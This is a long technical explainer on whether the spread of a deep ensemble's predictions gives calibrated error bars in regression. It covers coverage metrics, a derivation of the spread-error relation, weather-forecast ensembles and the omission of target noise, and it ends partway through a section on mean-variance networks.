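# Is Deep-Ensemble Disagreement a Calibrated Measure of Uncertainty Before Conformal Correction?

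## What a deep ensemble reports and what calibration requires

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, called members, trained separately on the same task. Each member makes its own prediction for an input. The user averages these predictions to get the ensemble's prediction and often uses their standard deviation as an error bar. The method is common in regression, where the target is a number such as the energy of a molecule or the biomass of a patch of forest. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls deep ensembles the gold standard among the uncertainty methods it surveys.

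Suppose five networks predict 10.2, 9.8, 10.1, 10.4 and 9.5 for one input. Their mean is 10.0 and their standard deviation is 0.32. A user who writes "10.0 ± 0.32" is claiming that the true value probably lies within a few tenths of 10. But the standard deviation depends only on the five predictions, so it would still be 0.32 if the true value were 13. The user has to check on examples with known answers whether the spread of the predictions matches their error.

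A deep ensemble can fail this check. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes ten networks that approximate computationally intensive crash simulations of a bumper beam. Nine of them reached errors between 2.45 and 2.50 percent on held-out simulations. The tenth trained poorly and reached 6.69 percent, but the researchers kept it because they considered this kind of disagreement to be what an ensemble is meant to capture. Although an outlier widens the standard deviation, the uncertainty bands were still severely overconfident.

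### From five networks to an interval

The usual training recipe comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016; published at NeurIPS 2017). Every member trains on the whole training set, but with different random initial weights and a different ordering of the examples. These differences are enough to produce different solutions because a network's training loss has many local minima. Ensembles of decision trees traditionally use bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the data. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks worse. They recommend using M = 5 members.

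Write $f_1(x), \dots, f_M(x)$ for the members' predictions on one input $x$. The ensemble mean and the spread are

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(x), \qquad s(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\bigr)^2}.$$

The sum runs over members at a fixed input, so each input has its own spread. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, turn these two numbers into what they call a naive prediction interval,

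$$\bar f(x) \pm z\,s(x),$$

where $z$ is a Gaussian quantile: 1.645 for a 90 percent interval, 1.96 for 95 percent. The five networks above give 10.0 ± 0.52, or 9.48 to 10.52. Some authors divide by M − 1 instead of M, which raises the spread from 0.32 to 0.35. With five members that makes every interval 12 percent wider, so it is worth knowing which formula a study used.

The construction treats the predictions as a sample from a normal distribution and uses that distribution as a forecast of the true value. Nothing in the training ensures that this forecast is valid. Dewolf and colleagues themselves warn that practical ensembles are often ad hoc and only roughly approximate the Bayesian calculation that would justify using the distribution this way.

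In the 2017 recipe, each member outputs a variance as well as a prediction, and the ensemble's total variance is the average of those variances plus the squared spread. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues described the spread alone, from networks trained on squared error, as a "commonly used heuristic" and tried to improve on it. The heuristic is still in use. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a study of forest biomass, calls it the standard ensemble and tests it alongside a version whose members also predict variance.

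### Coverage and the reliability curve

An interval makes a claim that anyone with labelled data can count. Its nominal level is the share of true values it promises to contain. Its coverage is the share it does contain, which for $n$ test examples is

$$\hat C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf 1\{\,y_i \in I(x_i)\,\},$$

with $y_i$ the true value, $I(x_i)$ the interval, and the indicator equal to 1 when the value falls inside. Intervals are calibrated at the 90 percent level when 90 percent of the true values land in them. Lower coverage means that they are too narrow, or overconfident.

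A method can achieve full coverage with intervals that span every possible value, but such intervals are useless. Dewolf and colleagues therefore report the average width, upper bound minus lower bound, alongside coverage. Of two methods with the same correct coverage, the one with narrower intervals is more informative. For the naive interval, the width at $x$ is $2z\,s(x)$.

Coverage at a single level can also be right by accident, so researchers draw a reliability curve. They compute the 10 percent interval for each of a set of examples the networks never trained on, and measure the fraction of true values inside. They repeat this for 20 percent, 30 percent and so on up to 90, then plot observed coverage against nominal level. A calibrated method's points lie on the diagonal, and a curve below it means the intervals are too narrow. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues drew this plot for the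 heuristic they criticised, whose 80 percent intervals held only about 20 percent of the true values on a dataset of song release years.

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, use a one-sided variant. For each level $p$, they count how many true values are below the model's predicted $p$-quantile. This detects a fault that central intervals can miss. If an ensemble predicts too high everywhere but has wide enough intervals, its coverage may look correct even though far too many true values are below its median.

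### Ranking and scale

People expect two things of an error bar, but studies often test one and then make claims about the other. Inputs with a larger spread should have larger errors (ranking), and the spread should be the right size (scale). The invented numbers below show how much an error bar's performance on the two can differ. For comparison, the last two columns show a constant error bar of 3.32, the root-mean-square error over the five inputs.

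| Input | Absolute error | Spread | Half-width of naive 90% interval | Covered? | Half-width with constant error bar | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.16 | no | 5.46 | yes |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | 0.33 | no | 5.46 | yes |
| C | 3 | 0.3 | 0.49 | no | 5.46 | yes |
| D | 4 | 0.4 | 0.66 | no | 5.46 | yes |
| E | 5 | 0.5 | 0.82 | no | 5.46 | yes |

The spread ranks the errors perfectly, so its Spearman correlation with them, which compares only ranks, is 1. But the spread is ten times too small, and its intervals miss every true value. Multiplying all the spreads by ten would correct the scale without changing the ranks. Conformal prediction estimates such a multiplier from labelled examples.

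By contrast, the constant error bar is the right size on average, but it is the same for A and E. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) notes more generally that a model attaching its average error to every prediction passes calibration metrics but is of little use.

To measure scale directly, divide the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean by the root-mean-square spread:

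$$R = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \bigl(y_i-\bar f(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i s(x_i)^2}}.$$

In the table, R is 10. If the errors at every input are Gaussian with a standard deviation R times the spread, R also determines the coverage. A nominal 90 percent interval then covers 59 percent of outcomes at R = 2, 42 percent at R = 3 and 13 percent at R = 10.

Weather forecasters have long used the inverse, the spread-skill ratio, for ensembles of forecasts. *GenCast* (2023), on a machine-learning weather model, computes the spread with M − 1 in the denominator and multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt{(M+1)/M}$ to allow for the limited number of members. A ratio below 1 suggests that the forecasts are too tightly bunched, provided that bias is small; *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) includes the same condition. A ratio of 1 does not guarantee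 calibration, because intervals that are too wide in one region can offset intervals that are too narrow in another. *Lost in Latent Space* (2025), on neural emulators of physical systems, therefore treats a ratio of 1 as necessary but not sufficient for a perfect forecast.

Besides Spearman correlation, ranking can be tested with a sparsification plot. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, which is to discard the most uncertain example, recompute the average error of the rest, and repeat. If the uncertainty ranks the examples well, the average error keeps falling, nearly as fast as if they were discarded in order of true error, largest first. Multiplying every spread by the same number doesn't change the order of removal, so neither the plot nor the correlation can show whether the spreads have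 the right scale.

Some decisions need only a ranking. In *TACK*, Ribes, Dunlop and Mercado (2026) predict how well candidate drug molecules make a cell destroy a chosen protein. Their models came from different rounds of cross-validation, so they were trained on different parts of the data. The variance among the models correlated with the error at 0.36 for potency and 0.69 for maximum effect. The researchers propose using this variance to prioritize experiments, for which a ranking is enough. A correlation of 0.36 is also better than it sounds, because even a perfect error bar gives only the typical size of an error. Individual errors vary by chance, so the correlation stays below 1. But even a high correlation cannot justify a safety margin, or any other decision that depends on the width of the interval.

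An ensemble's ability to rank its errors can improve while its calibration gets worse. Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, trained ensembles of ten networks to predict molecular energies. The training data came from the lower-energy half of each molecule's configurations, and one test set held configurations from above the 55th percentile. The uncertainty ranked errors better on these high-energy configurations than on familiar ones, but its calibration error grew about fourfold for networks trained from scratch and sevenfold for networks with pretraining. High-energy errors are larger and easier to rank, but the predicted uncertainty underestimates them by more. This uncertainty was the sum of the members' own variance estimates and their disagreement, so the result doesn't test disagreement alone. The calibration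 error also compares variances rather than standard deviations, so the error bars would need less widening than the factors of four and seven suggest.

### Coverage on average and coverage for a given input

Coverage as defined so far is an average over all inputs, and statisticians call it marginal. Conditional coverage asks for the nominal level at each input separately. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, write the two requirements as

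$$P\bigl(Y \in I(X)\bigr) = 1-\alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\bigl(Y \in I(X)\mid X\bigr) = 1-\alpha \ \text{ for almost every } X,$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the nominal level. Suppose that four inputs in five are easy and get 97.5 percent coverage, while the rest are hard and get 60 percent. Marginal coverage is exactly 90 percent, and anyone who works on the hard cases sees an error bar that fails four times in ten. This is where ranking pays off in coverage. A constant error bar tends to produce just this pattern, and a spread that grows on hard inputs can even it out.

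Exact conditional coverage is generally unattainable without strong assumptions about the data, and it is also hard to check. A particular input usually occurs only once in a test set, so coverage can't be estimated for that input alone. The common substitute is to sort inputs into groups and compute coverage in each, but estimates from small groups are noisy. With 20 examples and a true coverage of 90 percent, chance alone moves the observed coverage by about 7 points. Braun and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict from the input whether the interval will contain the true value. If conditional coverage holds, no classifier can do better than always predicting a 90 percent probability, so one that does better on fresh data reveals a violation. A classifier that does no better doesn't prove that conditional coverage holds, because it may be too weak to detect a violation.

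### Metrics that contradict one another

Researchers often reduce calibration to a single score, but the scores disagree. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) compared 13 metrics on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets. For each dataset, they trained a five-member ensemble that predicted both a mean and a variance, then checked whether the metrics ranked the datasets in the same order.

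The metrics fell into two groups. Scoring rules that evaluate the whole predicted distribution, such as the negative log-likelihood, moved together with prediction error. The other group consists of metrics that count how many true values fall within given limits. On the first real dataset, the ensemble was highly reliable by the scoring rules but ranked last by the counting metrics. The same groups appeared on the synthetic data, which had no noise, so noise cannot explain the split. Wibbeke and colleagues then applied four standard recalibration methods. For nearly every dataset and method, at least one metric improved and another worsened, so an author could report only the one that improved.

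They also took simulated predictions with correct uncertainty, degraded them, and checked which metrics worsened by at least 3 percent. When they shrank every standard deviation by a tenth, the counting metrics worsened by that much and the scoring rules mostly did not. Much of this difference is arithmetic. For a Gaussian with a true standard deviation of 1, the shrinkage raises the expected negative log-likelihood from 1.419 to 1.431, less than one percent. It also lowers the coverage of a 90 percent interval to 86 percent, and because a metric that measures the distance from the nominal level starts near zero, its relative change is very large. The contradiction therefore arises partly because the metrics measure different things. An ensemble with small errors and poor error bars can do well on a score that combines accuracy with uncertainty and badly on one that only counts coverage.

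Two metrics came out as the most dependable. The expected normalized calibration error, or ENCE, sorts the test examples into B bins by predicted standard deviation and compares predicted with actual error in each:

$$\mathrm{ENCE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|\mathrm{RMV}_b-\mathrm{RMSE}_b|}{\mathrm{RMV}_b}.$$

Here RMV is the root of the mean predicted variance in the bin and RMSE is the root-mean-square error. Binning exposes local miscalibration that the overall ratio R averages out. The score penalizes spreads that are too small more heavily than spreads that are too large. A spread ten times too small contributes 9, while one ten times too large contributes 0.9. The coverage width-based criterion multiplies the average width by a penalty that applies when coverage is below the nominal level. It tests only one level, and the size of the penalty depends on a constant the user chooses.

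In the journal version of the study, Wibbeke and colleagues endorse these two metrics only within their own test framework, which assumes Gaussian uncertainty. They also found the metrics unreliable on small test sets and recommend at least 500 to 1,000 examples. The crash study had five held-out simulations, so it could reach that number only by counting neighbouring points on the same bumper as separate examples.

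## When the spread equals the error: a derivation

A simple model of where errors come from predicts the ratio R of error to spread. Write the true value at an input $x$ as

$$y = f(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $f(x)$ is the average true value for that input and $\varepsilon$ is target noise, the variation that no model could predict from the input. The noise has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Write the prediction of member $m$ as

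$$f_m(x) = f(x) + b(x) + \delta_m(x).$$

The shared error $b(x)$ is the error that would remain after averaging infinitely many members. All members have it because they learn from the same examples with the same architecture. The seed variation $\delta_m(x)$ is the rest of member m's error, which comes from its random initialisation and data order. It has mean zero by construction, has variance $v$, and is independent between members because they train separately. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, use this decomposition for an ensemble of networks that predict river flow.

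### The matching condition

Averaging M members leaves $f$ and $b$ as they are and replaces the seed variations by their mean $\bar\delta$. The error of the ensemble mean is therefore

$$y - \bar f(x) = \varepsilon - b(x) - \bar\delta(x).$$

The mean of M independent terms with variance $v$ has variance $v/M$. The noise in a test label is independent of the members, which never trained on that label. When we square the error and average over noise and seeds, the cross terms vanish:

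$$\mathbb E\bigl[(y-\bar f)^2\bigr] = \sigma^2 + b^2 + \frac{v}{M}.$$

For the spread, subtract the ensemble mean from one member. Both $f$ and $b$ cancel, which leaves $\delta_m - \bar\delta$. The sum of squares is

$$\sum_{m}(\delta_m-\bar\delta)^2 = \sum_m \delta_m^2 - M\bar\delta^2,$$

and its expected value is $Mv - v = (M-1)v$. Dividing by M − 1 gives an expected squared spread of exactly $v$. Dividing by M gives $v(1-1/M)$, which is 20 percent less for five members. From here on the spread divides by M − 1 unless the text says otherwise.

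The expected squared error and the expected squared spread are equal only if

$$\sigma^2 + b^2 = v\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right).$$

The left side depends on the data and on what the networks have in common. The right side depends on how much the networks' predictions vary with the random seed. Nothing in training makes the two sides equal, because each member minimises a loss that has no term for the other members' predictions. Changing the learning rate or stopping earlier can change $v$ but not $\sigma^2$. Adding members doesn't make the sides equal either, because as M grows, the error tends to $\sqrt{\sigma^2+b^2}$ and the spread to $\sqrt v$, and these can differ by any amount.

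### One spread, two very different errors

An ensemble of five members with $v = 0.25$ typically has a spread of 0.5. Suppose first that the target noise has standard deviation 1 and that the shared error varies across inputs like a normal variable with standard deviation 0.5. The expected squared error is 1 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 1.30, and its root is 1.14, about 2.3 times the spread. A naive 90 percent interval extends 1.645 × 0.5 = 0.82 to each side of the prediction. This is only 0.72 standard deviations of the actual error, so the interval covers about 53 percent of the true values. This calculation assumes that the spread is exactly 0.5 at every input. With five networks, the spread varies by chance, which lowers the coverage to 49 percent, as calculated below.

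If we remove the noise and the shared error but keep the same seed variation, the squared error is $v/M$ = 0.05 and its root is 0.22. The spread is still 0.5, so the error bar is about 2.2 times too wide. The spread is a standard deviation, which estimates how far a single member is from the truth. Averaging makes the ensemble mean more accurate than a typical member, and its error is the standard error, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt M$. With 20 members, the error bar would be 4.5 times too wide.

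A user sees a spread of about 0.5 in both cases, while the errors differ by a factor of five.

### What the early neural-network papers proved

Researchers knew the basic algebra in the 1990s, though they first used it for another purpose. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, called the squared spread the "ambiguity" and related it to the error by an exact identity. With equal weights and a spread that divides by M, it is

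$$(y-\bar f)^2 = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(y-f_m)^2 - s^2.$$

At every input, the ensemble's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the squared spread. This requires no assumptions about distributions. In the noisy example above, the members' average squared error is 1.5 and the squared spread is 0.2 on average, which gives the ensemble's squared error of 1.3 computed before.

In this identity, disagreement *reduces* the ensemble's error. If two ensembles have equally accurate members, the one whose members disagree more has the more accurate average, so Krogh and Vedelsby looked for ways to increase disagreement, such as holding out different examples from each network. The ensemble's squared error can't be negative, so the squared spread is a lower bound on the members' average squared error. It isn't a lower bound on the ensemble's own error, since five scattered predictions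 can happen to average to the right answer. The spread gives no upper bound on either error. Krogh and Vedelsby pointed out that strongly biased networks compute similar functions and can agree even far from the training data, so a small spread does not imply a small error.

They used the ambiguity to choose training examples, which requires only a ranking of the inputs. They trained five networks on a square wave, adding one example at a time. At each step they labelled the input with the largest ambiguity out of 800 random ones. These networks generalised significantly better than networks trained on randomly chosen examples.

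In 1996, Heskes's *Practical confidence and prediction intervals* moved from ensemble disagreement to intervals and distinguished two kinds that the naive interval merges. A confidence interval should contain $f(x)$, the average true value, while a prediction interval should contain $y$ and is always wider because it must also allow for target noise. Heskes derived only the confidence interval from the ensemble's spread. For the prediction interval, Heskes trained a separate small network to estimate the noise variance from the errors on examples that the members had not trained on.

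In a synthetic test with 25 networks and 50 training examples, nominal 68 percent intervals covered 65 percent of the test points. A simpler method, which ignored the networks' uncertainty and estimated the noise from training errors, covered 58 percent. Heskes attributed most of the difference to the use of held-out errors, so the test is weak evidence for the spread itself. Heskes's method also treated bias as negligible. He called this a weak point, because networks trained on limited data tend to smooth over sharp peaks and so all miss in the same direction.

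Heskes trained each network on a random resample of the data. The members of such an ensemble differ partly because their data differ, so the spread picks up some of the error that comes from having a limited sample. The members of a modern deep ensemble all train on the same data, and that error moves into $b$. Heskes returned to the problem a quarter of a century later. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, write the variance of the ensemble mean as

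$$\sigma^2_{\text{classical}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{optim}}}{M},$$

where the first term comes from the random noise in the training targets and the second from random optimisation. Only the second shrinks with more members, and only the second shows up in the spread.

To estimate the missing term, Sluijterman and colleagues save a copy of each member late in its training. They simulate new targets from the member's predicted mean and variance, then repeat the last part of the training on those targets. Because the network starts close to its final state, it should end up near the same minimum of the loss, so that the change in its prediction reflects the new targets rather than a new seed. The method recovers one part of the shared error, but not a bias like the smoothed peak, because their model has no term for it.

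### If the truth were one more member

There is an ideal case in which the spread would be a legitimate forecast of the error. Suppose the true value is exchangeable with the members: swapping it with any member's prediction would leave the joint distribution unchanged. In the model above, this requires that $b = 0$ and that the noise $\varepsilon$ has the same distribution as the seed variation, so $\sigma^2 = v$. The expected squared error is then

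$$v + \frac vM = v\left(1+\frac1M\right).$$

The scatter of the true value contributes $v$. The extra $v/M$ arises because the average of a few members is not exactly the centre of their distribution. For five members, the error is therefore $\sqrt{1.2}$, or about 1.10, times the spread. Even for an ideal ensemble, R approaches 1 only as the number of members grows.

Gallant and Wilson state that this ideal holds when the members have no shared error and the data have no unmodelled noise. Those two conditions are not enough for networks that each output a single number, because they make the error of a five-member ensemble less than half the spread, as computed above. The truth must also scatter as widely as the members' predictions. For networks trained on squared error, that would be a coincidence, because each member estimates the average outcome rather than an individual one.

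Suppose the coincidence holds and all the distributions are Gaussian. The error $y-\bar f$ is normal with variance $v(1+1/M)$. The squared spread follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, independently of the ensemble mean. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{y-\bar f}{s\sqrt{1+1/M}} \sim t_{M-1},$$

Student's t distribution. The naive interval covers the truth when $|y-\bar f| \le 1.645\,s$, so its coverage is

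$$P\left(|t_{M-1}| \le \frac{1.645}{\sqrt{1+1/M}}\right).$$

For M = 5 the limit is 1.50, and a t variable with four degrees of freedom falls within it 79 percent of the time. If the spread is calculated with a divisor of M instead of M − 1, as in the formula Dewolf and colleagues give for the naive interval, the limit falls to 1.34 and the coverage to 75 percent. So at the ensemble size Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend, a nominal 90 percent interval misses 21 to 25 percent of the true values even if every other assumption holds.

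| Members | Coverage, dividing by M − 1 | Coverage, dividing by M | Correct multiple of the spread (M − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.2% | 75.0% | 2.34 |
| 10 | 84.9% | 82.9% | 1.92 |
| 20 | 87.5% | 86.6% | 1.77 |
| 50 | 89.0% | 88.7% | 1.69 |

Most of the lost coverage comes from random variation in the computed spread. With five members, the computed spread is less than half its true value at about one input in eleven, and intervals there usually miss the truth. At other inputs the spread is too large, but widening an interval that already contains the truth does not raise coverage. The last column corrects this fault alone, by replacing 1.645 with the t quantile times $\sqrt{1+1/M}$. For the five predictions in the opening example, the 90 percent interval would grow from 10.0 ± 0.52 to 10.0 ± 0.83.

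The same calculation covers the other cases. Each row below assumes five members, $v$ = 0.25 and normally distributed noise. Any shared error is also normally distributed across inputs.

| Case | $\sigma^2 + b^2$ | Root-mean-square error | R | Coverage of naive 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and shared error | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.28 | 49% |
| Truth exchangeable with members | 0.25 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 79% |
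| Error exactly equal to spread | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 82% |
| No noise, no shared error | 0 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 98% |

An ensemble of five can thus pass the test R = 1 exactly and still cover only 82 percent.

Some checks are more sensitive to ensemble size than R is. A common one divides each squared error by the squared spread at the same input, averages the results, and compares the average with 1. For Gaussian members exchangeable with the truth, the expected average is $(1+1/M)(M-1)/(M-3)$, which is 2.4 for five members and infinite for three, because a few inputs where the members happen to agree closely dominate it. A value of 2.4 from five networks is therefore not evidence that the networks are miscalibrated. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) gives a formula that converts this average from one ensemble size to another.

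### The spread-error relation in weather forecasting

The expectation that spread should match error is better justified in meteorology. A conventional weather ensemble runs a model many times from slightly different estimates of the current atmosphere, sometimes with random terms in the physics as well. Each run is meant to be a way the weather could turn out, so forecasters design the runs to be exchangeable with the truth. The spread also includes the chaotic part of the weather, which would be target noise for a network that predicts averages.

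If the design succeeds, then over many forecasts the mean squared error of the ensemble mean equals $(M+1)/M$ times the mean squared spread. *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (Roberts and Leutbecher, 2024) gives the factor as $(M+1)/(M-1)$ because it computes the squared spread by dividing by $M$ instead of $M-1$. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) credits Fortin and colleagues (2014) with a proof that needs only exchangeability. Earlier derivations assumed that the members and the truth were independent draws.

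Krogh and Vedelsby's identity gives a short proof. By this identity, the ensemble mean's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their squared spread, computed with divisor $M$. Let $S$ be the expected squared spread computed with divisor $M-1$. The expected squared difference between two members is then $2S$. If the truth is exchangeable with the members, its expected squared difference from each of them is also $2S$, so this is their expected average squared error. The expected squared spread with divisor $M$ is $S(1-1/M)$, so the ensemble mean's expected squared error is $2S - S(1-1/M) = S(1+1/M)$.

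ECMWF, the European weather centre, uses the relation to track its operational ensemble. It compared the yearly average spread and error for 1996, 2005 and 2014 in forecasts of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals over the northern hemisphere. Over those years, the error fell at every forecast range and the spread came closer to matching it.

Even in a perfect ensemble, spread and error need not be highly correlated, as Whitaker and Loughe argued in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill* (1998). In the extreme case where $v$ is the same at every input and all distributions are Gaussian, the computed spread varies only by chance, and its correlation with the size of the error is zero even when the truth is exchangeable with the members. Whitaker and Loughe expected the correlation to be larger where the spread varies a lot from day to day,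 and the spread to be most informative when it is unusually large or small.

The spread can also match the error when the ensemble has a systematic fault. Dirkson and Buehner simulated 50-member ensembles from normal distributions whose parameters they chose. In one experiment, the truth had variance 1 across forecasts and each member had variance 4, so the members exaggerated every departure from the average. The covariance was 3.3 between two members and 1.8 between a member and the truth. The expected squared spread is therefore 4 − 3.3 = 0.7. The expected squared error is 1 + 3.3 − 2 × 1.8 = 0.7, apart from a small term for ensemble size. The simulated ensembles satisfied both this relation and another standard check, the rank histogram, almost exactly. The rank histogram counts how often the truth lands in each gap between the sorted members.

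But whenever the ensemble mean was far from average, the truth was usually closer to average than most members were. With these covariances, multiplying the ensemble mean by 0.54 would reduce the typical error from about 0.84 to 0.15. The shared error was large and predictable, but the spread happened to match it on average. A deep ensemble that systematically overshoots could pass the R test in the same way.

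Forecasters often subtract a constant bias before computing the spread-error ratio, because the bias distorts it. Roberts and Leutbecher found that with only five years of past forecasts, the ratio can vary by 12 percent in either direction depending on how the bias is subtracted. Forecasters also subtract the variance of measurement error when they compare a forecast with observations, because they want to know the error against the true weather. Users of a deep ensemble must also decide whether to include measurement error, which belongs in $\sigma^2$ if the interval is supposed to contain the next *measured* value.

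### Recent tests of AI ensembles

AI weather models show that training can bring spread and error together if the objective includes both. Some developers train on the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, for which lower is better. For an outcome $y$ and independent draws $X$ and $X'$ from the forecast, it equals

$$\mathbb E|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|.$$

The first term penalises distance from the truth and the second rewards disagreement. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* explains that a forecast gets the best expected score when it has the same distribution as the data. When networks are trained separately on squared error, the loss has no term that rewards disagreement.

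Several recent systems have a spread-skill ratio (the inverse of R) close to the ideal value of 1. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports ratios near 1 for its own global model and finds that GenCast mostly has too much spread. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), the ratio is between 0.43 and 0.68 for the estimate of the current weather, between 0.91 and 1.10 after one day, and between 0.92 and 0.97 on average over the first ten days.

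Other generative models fall well short, such as the regional model in *HRRRCast* (2025), which averages about 0.6 on selected variables. Its variation comes only from random noise fed to the network, and its developers plan to vary the starting conditions too. In the decomposition, an error in shared starting conditions is part of $b$, and varying those conditions would move some of it into $v$.

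*Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) reports a spread-to-error ratio of about 0.43 at every lead time for a 16-member ensemble of short-range rain forecasts. The paper suggests spread calibration or larger ensembles as remedies. By the decomposition, a larger ensemble would not fix the ratio if the extra members came from the same model. Here $v/M$ is only about one percent of the squared error, so even infinitely many members would raise the ratio to at most 0.45.

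These models draw their members from a generative process. Gallant and Wilson applied the same test to an ensemble whose members differ only in their seeds. They trained ten recurrent networks with a squared-error loss on daily river flow in 269 catchments in western Canada and tested them on data from 2013 to 2022. They multiplied the spread by $\sqrt{(M+1)/M}$, so that the ideal ratio of error to spread is 1, and removed the average error within each group of days.

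The error was 2.1 times the corrected spread on days in the lowest tenth of predicted flow and 4.3 times in the highest tenth. The ratio of error to corrected spread was above 1 in all 269 catchments. It was 18 on the 603 catchment-days when the river's flow exceeded its maximum in the training data. This last ratio is less reliable, because selecting days by observed flow favours those the networks underpredicted, and because gauges are less accurate in extreme floods.

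With ten members and a corrected ratio U, the formula gives $\sigma^2 + b^2 = (1.1\,U^2 - 0.1)\,v$, where $b^2$ now counts only the part of the shared error that varies within a group. Noise and shared error together have nearly 5 times the variance of the seeds at low flow and about 20 times at high flow. The ratio alone doesn't determine how much of that total comes from each. Errors in the river gauges belong to the noise, while errors in the rainfall data that all ten networks receive can produce a shared error, and neither changes the spread.

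## Target noise that the spread leaves out

Target noise adds $\sigma^2$ to the squared error of the ensemble mean and nothing to the spread. The reason lies in the squared-error loss. For an input $x$ and a prediction $p$, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(y-p)^2\mid x\bigr] = \sigma^2(x) + \bigl(f(x)-p\bigr)^2.$$

Training can change only the prediction $p$. The noise term does not depend on $p$, so its gradient is zero, and the loss is lowest when $p$ equals the average target $f(x)$.

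Suppose houses with identical recorded features sell for 300,000 dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 30,000. Each ensemble member learns to predict about 300,000. Five members might agree to within 2,000 dollars, although the next sale could easily be 30,000 away from their predictions. With more training data, the members' predictions move closer to 300,000 and to each other, while sale prices vary as much as before. The naive interval can therefore lose coverage as the ensemble becomes more accurate.

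A network with enough parameters can also fit the noise in its training labels. Fitting this noise adds little to the spread, because all members train on the same labels and so share the resulting error. Members may interpolate differently between noisy labels, so the spread can grow somewhat where the data are noisy, but its size has no fixed relation to $\sigma$.

### The 2017 calibration experiment

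Lakshminarayanan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Year Prediction MSD, a dataset of song release years. The 80 percent intervals from their five squared-error networks contained only 20 percent of the test values. They also trained an ensemble of five mean-variance networks, which output a variance along with each prediction, and its reliability curve lay close to the diagonal.

The two ensembles were almost equally accurate, with root-mean-square errors of 8.92 and 8.89 years, so the difference in coverage comes from the error bars. If the errors are Gaussian and their standard deviation is the same multiple of the spread at every input, 20 percent coverage at the 80 percent level implies a multiple of about five. A typical error of nine years would then correspond to a spread of less than two years.

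On other datasets, the paper reports the negative log-likelihood. For a forecast with mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$, the score on one test value is

$$\tfrac12\log\bigl(2\pi\hat\sigma^2\bigr) + \frac{(y-\hat\mu)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2},$$

and lower is better. The second term becomes very large when the error is many times the stated standard deviation. The table gives averages over 20 random splits of each dataset.

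| Dataset | Five squared-error networks | Ten squared-error networks | One mean-variance network | Five mean-variance members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 17.28 | 10.61 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 16.07 | 8.96 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Power plant | 35.78 | 22.04 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
| Naval propulsion | −5.68 | −5.85 | −5.65 | −5.63 |

On Boston housing, going from five to ten squared-error networks cut the score from 17.28 to 10.61 but left the prediction error at 3.1, so the improvement must come from the error bars. Ten networks are less likely than five to agree closely by chance, and the score heavily penalises the tiny spreads that such agreement produces.

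Adding more members, however, cannot make the spread include the missing noise. If errors and seed variation are Gaussian with a constant ratio, the two scores imply that the score would approach about 8 with infinitely many members. That estimate is rough because the scores varied a lot between splits, but it is far above the 2.41 of five mean-variance members. Even a single mean-variance network, which has no disagreement, scored 2.55.

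The exception is the naval propulsion dataset, on which the spread alone did as well as the learned variance. Its data come from a simulator of a ship's gas turbine and contain little noise. None of these scores measures coverage, which Dewolf and colleagues later measured on ten datasets.

### Mean-variance members and the mixture variance

Nix and Weigend proposed training a network to predict its own noise in 1994, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues adopted their loss. Member $m$ outputs a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$, and training minimises

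$$\tfrac12\log\sigma_m^2(x) + \frac{\bigl(y-\mu_m(x)\bigr)^2}{2\sigma_m^2(x)},$$

which is the score above without its constant. The second term rewards a larger variance wherever errors are large. The first term stops the network from predicting a huge variance everywhere. For a group of examples with the same input, the loss is lowest when $\sigma_m^2$ equals their mean squared error, so the network learns how far the targets typically fall from its prediction.

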